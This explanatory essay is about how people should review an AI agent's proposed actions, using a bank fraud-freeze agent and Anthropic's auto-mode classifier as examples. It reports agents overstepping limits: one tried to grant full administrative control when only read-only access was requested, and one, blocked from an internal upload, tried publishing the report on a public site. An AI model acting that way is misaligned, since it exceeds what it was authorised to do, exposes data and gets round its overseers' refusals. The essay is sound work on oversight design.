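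A bank might use an agent that looks for fraud and asks an employee to approve each account freeze. The employee might see this summary: "Account ending 4417, likely takeover. Password reset from a new phone at 9.12, then £3,200 sent to a new payee. Recommend immediate freeze." The summary is clear and plausible, but it contains nothing the employee could use to discover that it is wrong.

| Question | What the approver needs | A mistake it could expose |
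|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's reading of the situation right? | The login and payment records themselves, with times, and the customer's earlier payments | The customer bought a new phone and paid a builder, as she had told the bank she would |
| Is the information current? | The account's status and staff notes at the moment of approval | The customer phoned at 9.40 and confirmed the payment |
| Is this the right target? | The account number in the payment record beside the one in the freeze command | The payment left account 4471, which belongs to someone else |

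The bank's software should fetch these records directly from its databases. If the agent copies them into its request, the approver sees only what the agent selected, along with any copying mistakes. The approver should also look at the records before reading the agent's recommendation, just as a fingerprint examiner should study the crime-scene print before seeing a suspect's.

Anthropic applied a similar principle to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. The classifier performed worse in tests when it also received the agent's messages and command results. But without those results, it can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. The bank's approver needs to see the records because the decision depends on them.

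Records may not show whether the customer or a thief with her password was responsible, since the two can look identical in a log. The employee therefore has to ask the customer, whose answer is evidence the agent did not have. The employee should call a number that the bank held before the password reset, because a thief could have changed the number on file afterwards.

The request should also state what the freeze will do. If the agent is wrong, blocking one payment is a minor inconvenience, but freezing the whole account could stop the customer's rent payment. The bank should let the agent hold the suspicious payment for an hour while an employee calls the customer, much as officers can watch a parked car while they wait for a record check. At four minutes each, full checks on 400 proposed freezes a day would take about 27 hours of work. Short holds would make the workload manageable,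 because the bank could do full checks only when the customer doesn't answer or denies making the payment.

### Where the plate-reader comparison breaks down

A sharp photograph can settle whether a plate reader read a plate correctly, but an AI agent's proposed action can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The agent had correctly identified who needed access and to what, but the role would have granted far more than anyone had asked for. An approver therefore needs to ask a fourth question, whether anyone authorised the full extent of the action.

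When a dispatcher rejects a misread, the matter is over, but an agent that meets an obstacle, such as a refusal, usually tries something else. Often the user wants it to. In another of Anthropic's cases, though, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and its next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An approver who refuses a command should also say what result to avoid, such as sending the report outside the company. Otherwise, the agent is free to reach the same result another way.

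Mistaken alerts also do much less harm when the agent is the one that has to stop. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the error rates in Anthropic's March test, auto mode would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so 83% of its blocks would be mistakes. That share is higher than Roseville's 71%, but it hardly matters because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block. Developers can therefore accept more false alerts from strict screening than a police department can. The bank's freeze is closer to the police case because a mistake harms the customer, who had no part in the decision.
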